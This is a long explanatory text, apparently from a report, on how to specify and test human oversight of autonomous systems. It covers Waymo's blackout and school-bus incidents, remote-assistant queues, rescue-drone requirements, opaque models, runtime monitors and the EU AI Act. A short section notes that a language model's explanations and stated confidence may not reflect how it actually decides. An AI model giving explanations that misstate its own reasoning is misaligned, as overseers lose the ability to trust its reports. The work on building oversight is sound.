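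The slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study would miss a 10-second deadline. The regulation doesn't rely on every driver meeting it, because the car stops if the driver doesn't respond. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake by itself, with full force if necessary, whereas Uber's design left that decision to the safety driver.

A stop can also create a danger. Regulation 157 requires the car to stop in the safest place it can reach, but a car that can't change lanes by itself stops in its own lane. On a busy road, other drivers then have to avoid it.

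A broader draft regulation, UN Regulation 185, covers automated driving, including cars that don't need a driver. A UN forum approved it in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object.

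*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the car-security company AUTOCRYPT, reports that under the new rules, a car that relies on a person to take over must check that the person is ready before it transfers control, and must bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), by the engineering association SAE, proposes clarifying that a system should aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it relies on a person.

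### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's taxis have no driver to take over, so they ask for help over a radio connection. On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune reported that some Waymo cars stopped in front of junctions with their hazard lights on, while others stopped in the middle and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo, which had hundreds of taxis in the city, suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

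According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars treat a junction with dark traffic signals as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and then take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that its choice was safe, and the outage caused a spike in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

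Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of taxis blocking the roads.

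The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered several explanations before Waymo published its own. The outage might have cut off the phone networks, leaving the cars unable to receive help. The cars might also have rejected the assistants' suggestions. Smith's third explanation, which fits Waymo's account best, is that companies may have poor methods for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than their staff can answer. Some taxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff answered requests mattered. A system that treats each car separately can't detect that freeing one car would free several behind it.

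Smith also objected to what the cars did while they waited. A system that drives without human help should keep moving safely or reach a safe stop by itself. If it merely pauses in a traffic lane, which a human driver would not do, he says it arguably belongs in the lower category of systems that need a person ready to take over.

Waymo explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It then began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency plans and more training for police and firefighters. The change for dark junctions moved a decision from the remote assistant to the car, which was probably reasonable, since the cars already had a rule for dark signals. But Waymo's account leaves out how often the assistants had disagreed with a car's plan,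 so nobody outside the company can judge how many mistakes the requests had prevented.

### How a queue forms

A small calculation shows why a system that works on ordinary days can fail during a blackout. Suppose a company runs 500 cars and a remote assistant needs 30 seconds for each request. The average number of busy assistants is

requests per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
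|---|---|---|
| Requests from each car | One every two hours | Six an hour |
| Requests from the fleet | 250 an hour | 3,000 an hour |
| Assistants busy on average | About 2 | 25 |

The company needs more people than these averages suggest because requests arrive irregularly. According to standard queueing theory, if requests arrive at random and answer times vary, a car on an ordinary day waits an average of 16 seconds with three assistants and 3 seconds with four.

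If the power fails while these four are on duty, they can answer 8 requests a minute, but 50 a minute arrive at first. After ten minutes, about 265 of the 500 cars are waiting. The backlog levels off only because waiting cars send no further requests. By then about 80 cars are still moving, and together they send the 8 requests a minute that the four can answer. Each of the other 420 cars waits almost an hour.

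Even if the assistants worked twice as fast, 340 cars would be stuck. The company could keep 25 or more people ready, but on ordinary days most of them would have nothing to do. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If each car went back to sending only one request every two hours, the four assistants could handle them.

The figures are invented, but the problem applies to any fallback triggered by low confidence. An unusual condition such as a blackout or fog lowers every machine's confidence at the same time. An average over ordinary days therefore underestimates the human's load when people most need the system to work. Six drones over a foggy river could overload their commander in the same way.

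### A prompt answer that was wrong

In Austin, Texas, a remote assistant answered a driverless car's question in time but gave the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" to the assistant, in Michigan, who replied "No". The car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out.

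Nobody was hurt. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't describe what the assistant could see on the screen, so it is too early to blame the mistake on carelessness.

A wrong "yes" would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer, but the wrong "no" sent it past children. A company could therefore require a second assistant to agree before a car may pass a possible school bus. The car could also stay stopped, even after a "no", while its own cameras still detected a stop arm, much as Nelson and colleagues' drone rejects an unsafe command. Either measure would take time, but here the car had time to wait.

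On 6 November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began to examine whether a software update that Waymo had finished eight weeks earlier was adequate. The update was meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the regulator's filing lists most of the incidents it had identified as happening after the update. It is unclear how many of them involved an answer from a remote assistant. School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has also raised concerns about companies' use of remote assistants.

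*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that later that month Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars for two other faults. Cars had entered closed motorway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. California had already banned them from its motorways. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then updated the software, and within days three more cars drove into lanes marked closed with cones.

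More remote assistants might not have prevented these errors. An assistant can help only if the car requests help, and nothing prompts a request when the car doesn't recognise a row of cones as a closure. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan describes a car that tried to overtake a police vehicle zigzagging across all lanes to slow the traffic. Most human drivers would know to stay behind it, even if they had never seen the manoeuvre.

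Hand signals also matter in a blackout. In San Francisco, police officers had to direct traffic at some of the dark junctions. A British proposal for guidance on the new UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would let manufacturers use remote intervention to follow such instructions. If manufacturers did this, each officer at a junction could lead to more requests when the assistants were busiest.

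### Requirements for the receiving end

A requirement that "a remote assistant shall confirm uncertain decisions" leaves out most of what went wrong in these cases. It needs at least a time limit, a default, an order of priority, a cap on requests and an assumption about staffing. For a fleet of driverless cars, the time limit and the default might read:

> When the car is unsure how to cross a junction with dark signals, the car shall request confirmation before it enters the junction.

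> If no remote assistant answers within 20 seconds, then the car shall turn away from the junction and park outside the traffic lanes.

The car has to send its request before it enters the junction, because stopping in the middle is not a safe default. Parking may be impossible too, for instance if other cars have closed in from behind. The designers then need another default, such as crossing at walking pace when the way is clear. They should also specify that a request disappears from the queue when its time limit expires. Otherwise the assistants spend their time on requests that no longer need an answer.

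The right default depends on how much harm each mistake does. With the values in the earlier drone example, if the probability of a victim is 0.5 and the commander doesn't answer, the average loss is 5 if the drone tracks the object and 500 if it ignores it. The drone should therefore start to track, even though this turns the request for approval into a veto window. But if several drones do this in fog, they may all follow logs. The requirement could let each drone track for one minute, then have it mark the position for a second visit and return to its search.

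For the order of requests, arrival time is a poor guide:

> When several requests are waiting, the fleet software shall display requests from cars blocking an emergency vehicle first, then requests from cars blocking other traffic, then all others in order of arrival.

This takes up Smith's point that freeing one car may free others. The drone software could start with the sightings that have the least time left, provided the commander can still answer before the person leaves the camera's view.

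The cap has to be well below what the staff can handle. In the example, four assistants can answer 8 requests a minute. At 5 requests a minute, the average wait is about 6 seconds. At 6 it rises to 15 seconds, and at 7 to 44. A company that wants answers within 20 seconds might limit the fleet to 5 a minute and let cars apply the default to the rest without asking. The cap should remove the least important requests first. A question about a school bus should still reach a person, and the car should stay where it is until it gets an answer.

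Staffing belongs among the environment assumptions because the software can't make anyone come to work:

> *Environment assumption:* Whenever cars are in service, at least four trained assistants are on duty and need 30 seconds per request on average.

The software can at least measure whether the assumption holds. Koopman's criticism that Waymo stopped its service too late leads to a further requirement:

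> If more than a tenth of the requests in the past five minutes have reached their time limit, then the fleet software shall stop accepting new passengers and direct all empty cars to park outside the traffic lanes.

This order reaches the cars only while the phone network works, so a car that loses contact needs its own rule for finding a place to park. The document should also name the manager accountable for the number of assistants, since the assistants have no authority to fix a shortage.

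## What an opaque model does to the division

A rule that requires a machine to alert its supervisor when it needs help works only if the machine can detect that need. A car that overlooks a row of cones cannot detect that it needs help with them. A black-box model makes such a rule, and the rest of the division of decisions, hard to write because nobody can link a requirement to a readable rule inside the model or say exactly where the model stops being reliable. Retraining can also move that boundary after everyone has agreed on the division.

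### Missing rules and unknown limits

Engineers who build critical systems normally link each requirement to the part of the system that fulfils it, a practice called traceability. In the drone's state-transition model, they can point to the condition for starting to track. But if the fire department also requires the drone to ignore its own firefighters in the water, engineers can't identify the part of the vision model that distinguishes a firefighter from a victim, or find out by reading the model whether such a part exists.

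*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), which draws on interviews with 19 people who work on such systems, reports that with an opaque model, it is hard to tell which component is at fault when a feature performs badly, or whether every component works and only the combination fails.

The training data is the closest thing an opaque model has to a readable rule. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) suggests treating it as the detailed requirements for a learned component. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls it an implicit specification, but adds that it is unclear how to express it formally. A set of 50,000 labelled pictures specifies the right answer only for those pictures.

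The model's unknown limits make fallbacks hard to specify. The requirement "The drone shall ask the commander whenever a picture is beyond the vision model's competence" fails the observe-and-control rule because the drone can't observe the limits of its own model. It can only observe substitutes, such as the confidence score or the amount of light. The score is no help if the model detects nothing, as happened with the darkened search pictures.

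Regulators have the same difficulty. Engineers specify conventional systems by deriving detailed requirements from general ones. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that this method may not fully describe learned behaviour, and that systems with learned components may be sensitive to model updates. EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a new version of its guidance in June 2026, so aviation's rules for learned components are still being developed.

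### Specifying how often the model is right

Engineers who can't specify how a model reaches its answers can still specify how often the answers have to be right. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives such a figure for a system that looks for "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. Pilots look for the signs themselves, and the system warns them if they are distracted. The derivation runs from the safety of the aircraft down to a single image:

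1. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.
2. As the aircraft approaches a sign, the model examines 12 images. A simple rule confirms the sign if the model has detected it in at least six of them, so the system fails only if the model misses it in seven or more.
3. If the model misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

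P(failure) = Σ C(12, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 7 to 12

4. This reaches the limit of 0.0002 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires the model to miss the sign in at most 10% of images, which gives a failure probability of about 0.00005.

Testers also need to know how many images to use. If they want the measured miss rate to be within ε of the true one, with a probability of at most δ that it isn't, they need at least

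ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

independent images. Pai chooses ε = 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ = 0.001, which gives about 26,000 images.

A tester can check "at most 10% of images" without knowing how the model recognises a sign. The calculation also shows that a fairly unreliable model can be part of a reliable system if a readable rule combines its answers. A drone could similarly wait for several detections before it starts tracking.

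However, the result depends heavily on the misses being independent, and twelve images of the same sign in the same glare are much alike. If glare caused the model to miss all twelve in 1% of approaches, the system would fail at least 50 times as often as the limit allows, even though the average miss rate per image could be below 10%. The model may likewise miss a swimmer in dark clothing in every frame.

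The figure also depends on how decisions are divided. The assessment treats a missing warning as a minor failure because the pilots remain the main safeguard. If the aircraft relied on the system alone, engineers would have to repeat the assessment and might set a much stricter figure. Likewise, the river drone's acceptable miss rate depends on whether anyone else is searching the same water. If a fire department sends fewer people to the riverbank because it has drones, it changes the assumption behind that rate.

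### Snow, glare and clothing

A miss rate is meaningless without the conditions in which it applies. Engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*. For cars, it might include types of road, traffic conditions and a maximum speed. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper, says that a learned component needs its own domain. For example, a drone may fly safely in fog that is too thick for its vision model to work.

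*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) listed the lack of a standard way to define such environments as an open problem. The people interviewed about car perception systems mentioned newer standards, but even with a standard format, a fire department would still have to work out which conditions matter on its river.

Suppose the department starts with snow, glare and clothing. "Snow" could mean flakes in the air, a white riverbank or a wet lens, and each may affect the model differently. A black wetsuit may be hard to see in dark water and easy to see against ice, so the effect of clothing depends on the background. Ten conditions with three levels each make 59,049 combinations, and testing each combination with 100 pictures would take almost six million pictures.

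The list may also omit something important. Abraham and colleagues describe finding the relevant conditions as an open challenge, because there are so many candidates and some features that influence a network may make no sense to people. They cite research in which vision models detected pedestrians with darker skin less well, a gap that testing for snow, glare and clothing would not reveal. The training data contained about 3.5 times as many examples of people with lighter skin.

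Even a complete list would need data to go with it. Abraham and colleagues point out that common image datasets label objects such as "person" but not the light, weather or terrain, so someone has to add those labels. An interviewee in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* raised the further problem of how a team would know that it had covered enough variety of children, and not just enough children.

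Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving the domain from recorded conditions instead of asking experts to write it. Their method addresses a problem with tables of permitted ranges, which can allow combinations of conditions that nobody has recorded. If a department had recorded flights only in heavy snow at 15 metres and in clear weather at 90 metres, such a table would also allow heavy snow at 90 metres.

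Their method gives each recorded condition a small region around it. For any new condition *x*, the software calculates a closeness αᵢ(*x*) to each record, which is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. It then combines them:

α(*x*) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(*x*))

If two records each give a closeness of 0.4, the total is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The condition belongs to the domain if the total reaches a threshold. Records of conditions known to lie outside the domain shrink the nearby regions. Heavy snow at 90 metres would be far from both kinds of flight, so the software would exclude it.

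Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and one aviation case. The method still requires someone to decide what to record. For example, a domain built from snowfall and height contains no information about wetsuits. Being inside the domain also shows only that a flight resembles earlier ones someone accepted as suitable, so the vision model's performance there needs a separate test.

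### Requirements on the data and comparison with people

Since the model learns from pictures, engineers also write requirements for the pictures. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) asks them to consider four qualities. For the river search, these might lead to the following:

| Quality | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Every picture shows the scene from a height and angle at which the drones fly |
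| Completeness | The collection includes every listed kind of weather, light and clothing |
| Accuracy | Two people have independently checked each "person" label |
| Balance | At least 5% of the pictures show people in snow |

The guidance gives a similar example for relevance: the sensor position has to match the one on the vehicle. A reviewer can check all four requirements, but none of them guarantees a good model. The interviewees in the car study could often estimate how accurate a component had to be, but found it hard to work out how accurate the labels had to be to achieve that. One suspected that labelers make more mistakes on pictures taken on rainy nights, which would make the labels least accurate in the conditions where accuracy matters most.

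Another approach uses human eyesight as the standard. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, start from the principle that a change in a picture that doesn't affect a person's answer shouldn't affect the model's either. They showed altered pictures to about 2,000 people to find out how much change people tolerate. They measured change on a scale from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1. For artificial frost on pictures of cars, the limit was 0.84 for correct answers, which leads to a requirement that a program can check:

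accuracy on frosted pictures ≥ accuracy on the originals, for changes up to 0.84

Hu and colleagues checked 13 models this way and found weaknesses existing methods had missed. The tests treat the model as a black box, so engineers can reuse them for any new model.

A list of conditions can also become long. They started from a checklist of computer vision hazards with 1,470 entries, of which 954 applied to changes in single images, and tested eight kinds of change.

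A rescue service would need to specify a minimum performance in addition to this comparison, because a model that finds only half the people in clear pictures meets the requirement if it also finds half of them in frosty ones. Human eyesight is also a modest standard for a drone meant to find people whom searchers overlook.

### When retraining moves the limits

Supervisors learn from experience when to trust a machine, and an update can make that experience misleading. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate, but it makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she accepts the wrong predictions.

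In an experiment on this effect, paid online workers played a game about sorting boxes. An AI system recommended an answer, and the player either accepted it or had the right answer computed. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for having the answer computed. They could profit only by learning which boxes the system got wrong, such as blue squares.

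Halfway through the 150 rounds, the system's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. When the new version made mistakes only on boxes that the old one had also got wrong, the players' results improved. When it made new kinds of mistakes, they did worse than players who had kept the less accurate version, because they had to learn again when to trust it. The players had to act on every box, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a supervisor who watches and only sometimes steps in.

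Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee a high compatibility score. In one test on predicting deaths in hospital, more training data made a model clearly better overall, but its compatibility with the old one was only 40%. The proposed remedy is to penalize the new model during training for mistakes on cases that the old version got right. This often improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, though pushing compatibility very high could reduce accuracy more.

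For the vision model, a requirement might read:

> Each new version of the vision model shall correctly classify at least 99% of the test pictures that the previous version classified correctly.

The remaining 1% could all show people in low sun, a condition in which the commander has learned to trust the model. The department therefore needs a separate figure for each condition, which again requires a complete list of conditions, and nobody knows how to produce one.

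### What an explanation should achieve

If the commander can't read the model, the drone could provide explanations, but the requirement "the drone shall explain its decisions" is too vague to check and doesn't specify what the explanations are for. When a drone starts to track an object, the commander has to decide whether to let it continue. She needs to know what the drone has done, what it may have found, and how she can check this herself. A picture with the object outlined gives her this information. A heat map of the pixels that influenced the model may show only that it responded to the dark shape she can already see.

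Developers need different explanations. According to Abraham and colleagues, explanations can reveal that a model relies on the background instead of the object, which developers can correct with new training data. Abraham and colleagues consider explanations of limited use during a flight when the drone has to act immediately. If it swerves to avoid a branch, the commander can read the reason only after the manoeuvre, when it can help an investigation but is too late to give her any control.

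*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, an early test of explanations for drone supervisors, reported that more detail could reduce understanding. The researchers showed short videos of simulated missions to 78 online workers, who each watched one, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. When two things happened at once, 64% of the workers who saw brief explanations understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed ones. This is a difference of only two or three people, since about 16 workers watched each video. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast.

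In another video, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it. Most workers understood what the drone was doing, but on average they answered only 23% of the questions about the situation correctly, compared with 62.5% for a video in which a drone correctly recognised mist. Five of the seven experienced participants believed the drone had found a person.

The researchers concluded that explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment can't establish this, because no group watched the same mistakes without explanations. It does show that explanations don't reliably protect viewers against a false detection. The design may have contributed, since it reserved detailed explanations for decisions with low confidence. The drone's confidence in the false detection was high, so viewers got a brief explanation when they most needed a reason to doubt it.

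Broader evidence gives little reason to expect explanations to solve the problem. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from them. EASA wants the level of explanation to fit the situation and warns that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little. A more useful requirement would therefore specify the evidence that the commander gets:

> When a drone switches to tracking, it shall send the drone commander the picture that triggered the switch, with the detected object outlined, and live video of the same spot.

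She can then form her own judgement of the shape in the water, provided she has time for more than a glance.

### Language models and long chains of actions

Language models can explain their decisions fluently, but the explanation is another output of the same model and is not guaranteed to describe how the model reached its decision. Mao and colleagues note that developers of software with generative AI can't see how the models reach their conclusions, and that organisations often struggle to trace decisions afterwards.

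Their confidence is also harder to define than a vision model's score. An engineer can ask a language model to state a percentage, but the model generates that figure as text, and it need not match how often the model is right. The engineer can instead read the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer, but these partly reflect the choice of wording. The engineer can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This would have revealed the language model's inconsistency about the damaged bicycle, but it wouldn't detect a mistake that a model makes every time.

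A fallback such as "ask when the stated confidence is below 80%" therefore needs a calibration test on labelled cases from the same task. Engineers have to repeat the test when the model or the wording of its instructions changes.

Even correct confidence figures can mislead when an AI agent takes many actions in a row. If each action depends on the ones before it, small risks add up. The following table assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them:

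| Chance that each action is right | All right after 10 actions | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |

Suppose an agent asks for help whenever its confidence in the next action is below 95%. If its confidence is always 98%, it completes 50 actions without asking, and the chance that all of them are right is 36%. For a 90% chance that all 50 are right, its confidence in each action would need to be about 99.8%. If that were the threshold, the agent would ask for help before every action.

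A better rule is to multiply the confidence figures and request a review when the product falls below 90%. At 98% per action, this happens after the sixth action, so the human gets about eight requests instead of 50. But each review covers six actions, and the rule still depends on the figures being right. If each action's true chance of being correct is 95%, the chance that all six are correct has already fallen to 74% by the first review. An agent that corrects its own mistakes will do better than these figures, while one that builds on an early mistake may do worse.

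Long chains also create decisions that nobody assigned. A drone's language model might classify a bicycle as relevant, move the search towards it and ask a second drone to help. Each step looks minor, and the drones may have permission for all of them. Together, the steps can leave the opposite bank unsearched, which is a decision that the incident commander would expect to make. A requirement can set a limit on the combined effect:

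> If a planned change would leave more than a fifth of the search area without a drone, then the central software shall request the incident commander's approval before the change.

The software can calculate the uncovered area without judging the language model's reasons. It can't calculate whether the victim is in it.

### Ways to work around the opacity

One response is to check the model's answers and ignore its reasons. EASA applies this idea to AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such checks in safety-related work, the tool needs approval to a level that matches the risk.

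In the river search, the commander can check a reported sighting by looking at the picture, but she could verify a report of nobody only by searching the same water again. A department could therefore let the model propose sightings but not declare a stretch of river clear. Where the model reports nobody, someone would then have to search in another way or accept the measured risk of a miss.

Engineers can also put a simple monitor between the model and the drone's controls. A monitor is a small, readable program that blocks or replaces an action that breaks a fixed rule, much as Nelson and colleagues' drone refuses a movement that would bring it too close to an obstacle. For example:

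> If a drone has tracked an object for three minutes without the drone commander's confirmation, then the drone shall mark the position and return to its search.

Engineers can verify this rule for every possible output of the vision model, so if the model mistakes a log for a victim, one drone spends at most three minutes tracking it, plus the flight back. But the rule applies equally to logs and victims, so the drone would also abandon a drowning person if the commander was busy. A search drone has no action that is safe in every case, whereas a drone in front of a wall may be able to stop safely.

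A monitor that could recognise victims would need its own vision model. Christensen and colleagues exclude learned detectors from their method because each would need training, evidence of its safety and another operating domain. A second model can still be useful if it makes different mistakes from the first, but the engineers then have two models that nobody can interpret.

Designers can limit the harm from mistakes by letting the machine act alone only when someone can reverse the action. A drone can stop tracking, but nobody can take back a flotation device it has dropped. This rule is clear for many decisions, as long as someone notices the mistake, although it is less clear when time matters. If a drone tracks a log by mistake, the commander can recall it in seconds, but she can't recover the ten minutes in which nobody searched the next bend.

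Finally, the department can set limits before the flight, which is a form of anticipatory oversight. It might permit tracking without approval only in daylight and without snow, because it has tested the model in those conditions. This doesn't help with a condition that nobody listed, and the tests apply only to the version of the model that the department used. The permission should therefore end with that version:

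> When a drone starts up with a vision model version that the fire department has not approved, the drone shall request the drone commander's confirmation before tracking any object.

The drone can't observe how competent its model is, but it can read a version number. Relying on that number leads to more requests for confirmation whenever an update arrives before the department has finished its tests, so the department has to schedule updates for times when its commanders can handle the extra work.

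## How to test whether human oversight works

When a fire department sends its commanders more sightings to confirm after a model update, it relies on them to judge the pictures correctly and in time. Testers can measure how often this environment assumption holds, and European law will soon give many organisations a reason to do so.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers human oversight mainly in two articles, both about "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring or credit decisions and some AI in products such as medical devices.

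*Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, tells providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

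| What the supervisor must be able to do | How a tester might check it in the river search |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Darken the video and see whether the commander notices that the model has stopped finding people |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Send her false sightings and count how many she confirms |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask her how often a detection with a score of 0.85 is right |
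| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Have her reject a sighting and check that the drone stops tracking |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Press the stop button in every phase of a flight |

The only number in Article 14 applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

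*Article 26*, also from the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the supporting standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

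A European rescue drone would probably come under these rules only indirectly, because the European Union chose to work through aviation's own rules. When the Commission writes such rules for AI safety components, it must take Article 14 into account but need not consider Article 26.

Authorities presume that a company complies with the Act if it follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially published for this purpose. The draft standard on human oversight, which Germany's standards institute, DIN, offers as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on reaction times, overload, testing for automation bias, and systems too fast for a person to correct in real time. It was still a draft when its public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026, the date DIN lists. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published practical advice to use until the standards are ready.

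### From a legal clause to a requirement

The clause on stopping the system looks like the easiest to test. For a drone, an engineer might write:

> When the drone commander presses the stop button, the drone shall abandon its current task within one second and hover.

> If a hovering drone's battery falls to the level it needs for the flight home, then the drone shall fly home.

A tester can press the button and time the response, but the engineer chose the one-second limit because Article 14 doesn't set one. The engineer also decided that hovering is a "safe state". Hovering may be unsafe if a rescue helicopter is approaching, and a drone that stops following a swimmer may itself be safe while the swimmer drifts out of view.

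The test also leaves out the commander, who may not realise that she should press the button even if it works every time. The clause on automation bias has a similar weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable *awareness* of this bias. A commander could describe automation bias correctly in an exam and still confirm that a picture of a log shows a person because the model labelled it "person".

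An inspector could turn both articles into a checklist and check for the button, the training course and the job description. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, accept that this would be simple but doubt that it would reduce risks effectively. No checklist would be complete, because one can always add more specific items, such as a maximum length for a supervisor's shift. They also find it unclear how often to repeat the assessment.

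Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that a regulator can observe procedure, such as whether a company has assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person could correct the system. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but he cites a study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. An inspector who checked only their qualifications would not have discovered this.

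### Effectiveness as reduced harm

The alternative to a checklist is to measure results. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm from the AI system less likely and less severe. They describe three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover:** the human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits.
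- **Error detection:** the human notices wrong outputs and decides whether to override them.
- **Synergy:** the human corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, up to the point where the two together do better than either would alone.

Counting the errors a supervisor catches is not enough to show that she reduces harm. Suppose an exercise contains 200 alerts, 20 showing victims and 180 showing logs. As in the earlier drone example, following a log counts as 10 units of harm, losing a victim as 1,000 and each check as 2. Without a commander, the drones follow every alert, and the total is 1,800. With a commander who checks every alert, the drones follow only ten logs, but she also rejects one victim. The total is 100 + 1,000 + 400 = 1,500, so her oversight reduces the harm slightly. If she rejected two victims, the total would be 2,500, which is worse than having no commander, even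 though she still caught 94% of the drones' mistakes.

Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight into at least three layers, because a person who judges single outputs can't see a problem that only appears over months. Their example is a hospital whose AI system looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects individual reports, safety officers watch for a gradual decline in the system's performance, and a committee can restrict its use to certain patients. In the river search, the layers might look like this:

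| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Drone commander | Engineer who reviews past missions | Fire department's safety officer |
| What they monitor | Alerts and live video | Confirmed and rejected sightings over several months | Training records and model versions |
| How they intervene | Stop or recall a drone | Change a threshold or have the model retrained | Suspend the use of the drones |
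| Error a tester could plant | A log labelled "person" | A slow fall in the share of people found | A model version that nobody has approved |

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight. Users first describe the task, the AI system and its known weaknesses, the people who work with it, and the organisation. For each layer, they then record the purpose of the oversight, the tools, the people and their authority, and the rules they work under. Finally, they describe how these people monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. Each entry is a testable claim. For instance, "The commander may recall any drone" is false if the software blocks her command.

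Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two people shared the oversight and that neither might feel responsible for it. They filled in the template themselves and did not measure whether it reduced harm, so the trials show that it can help people find gaps, but not that the resulting oversight works.

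### Planted errors

Testers can measure error detection by feeding mistakes into the system and counting how many the supervisor catches, as Dratsch and colleagues did with radiologists. In the river search, a tester could send the commander a picture of a log labeled "person" with a score of 0.9.

The test also needs correct alerts, because a commander who rejected everything would catch every planted log. The mix of correct and false alerts should resemble a real search. If half the alerts are false, she will expect false alerts and look harder than usual. She must also be able to observe the planted mistakes. If the tester hides a dummy in the water and the model sends no alert, the result measures the model's performance rather than hers.

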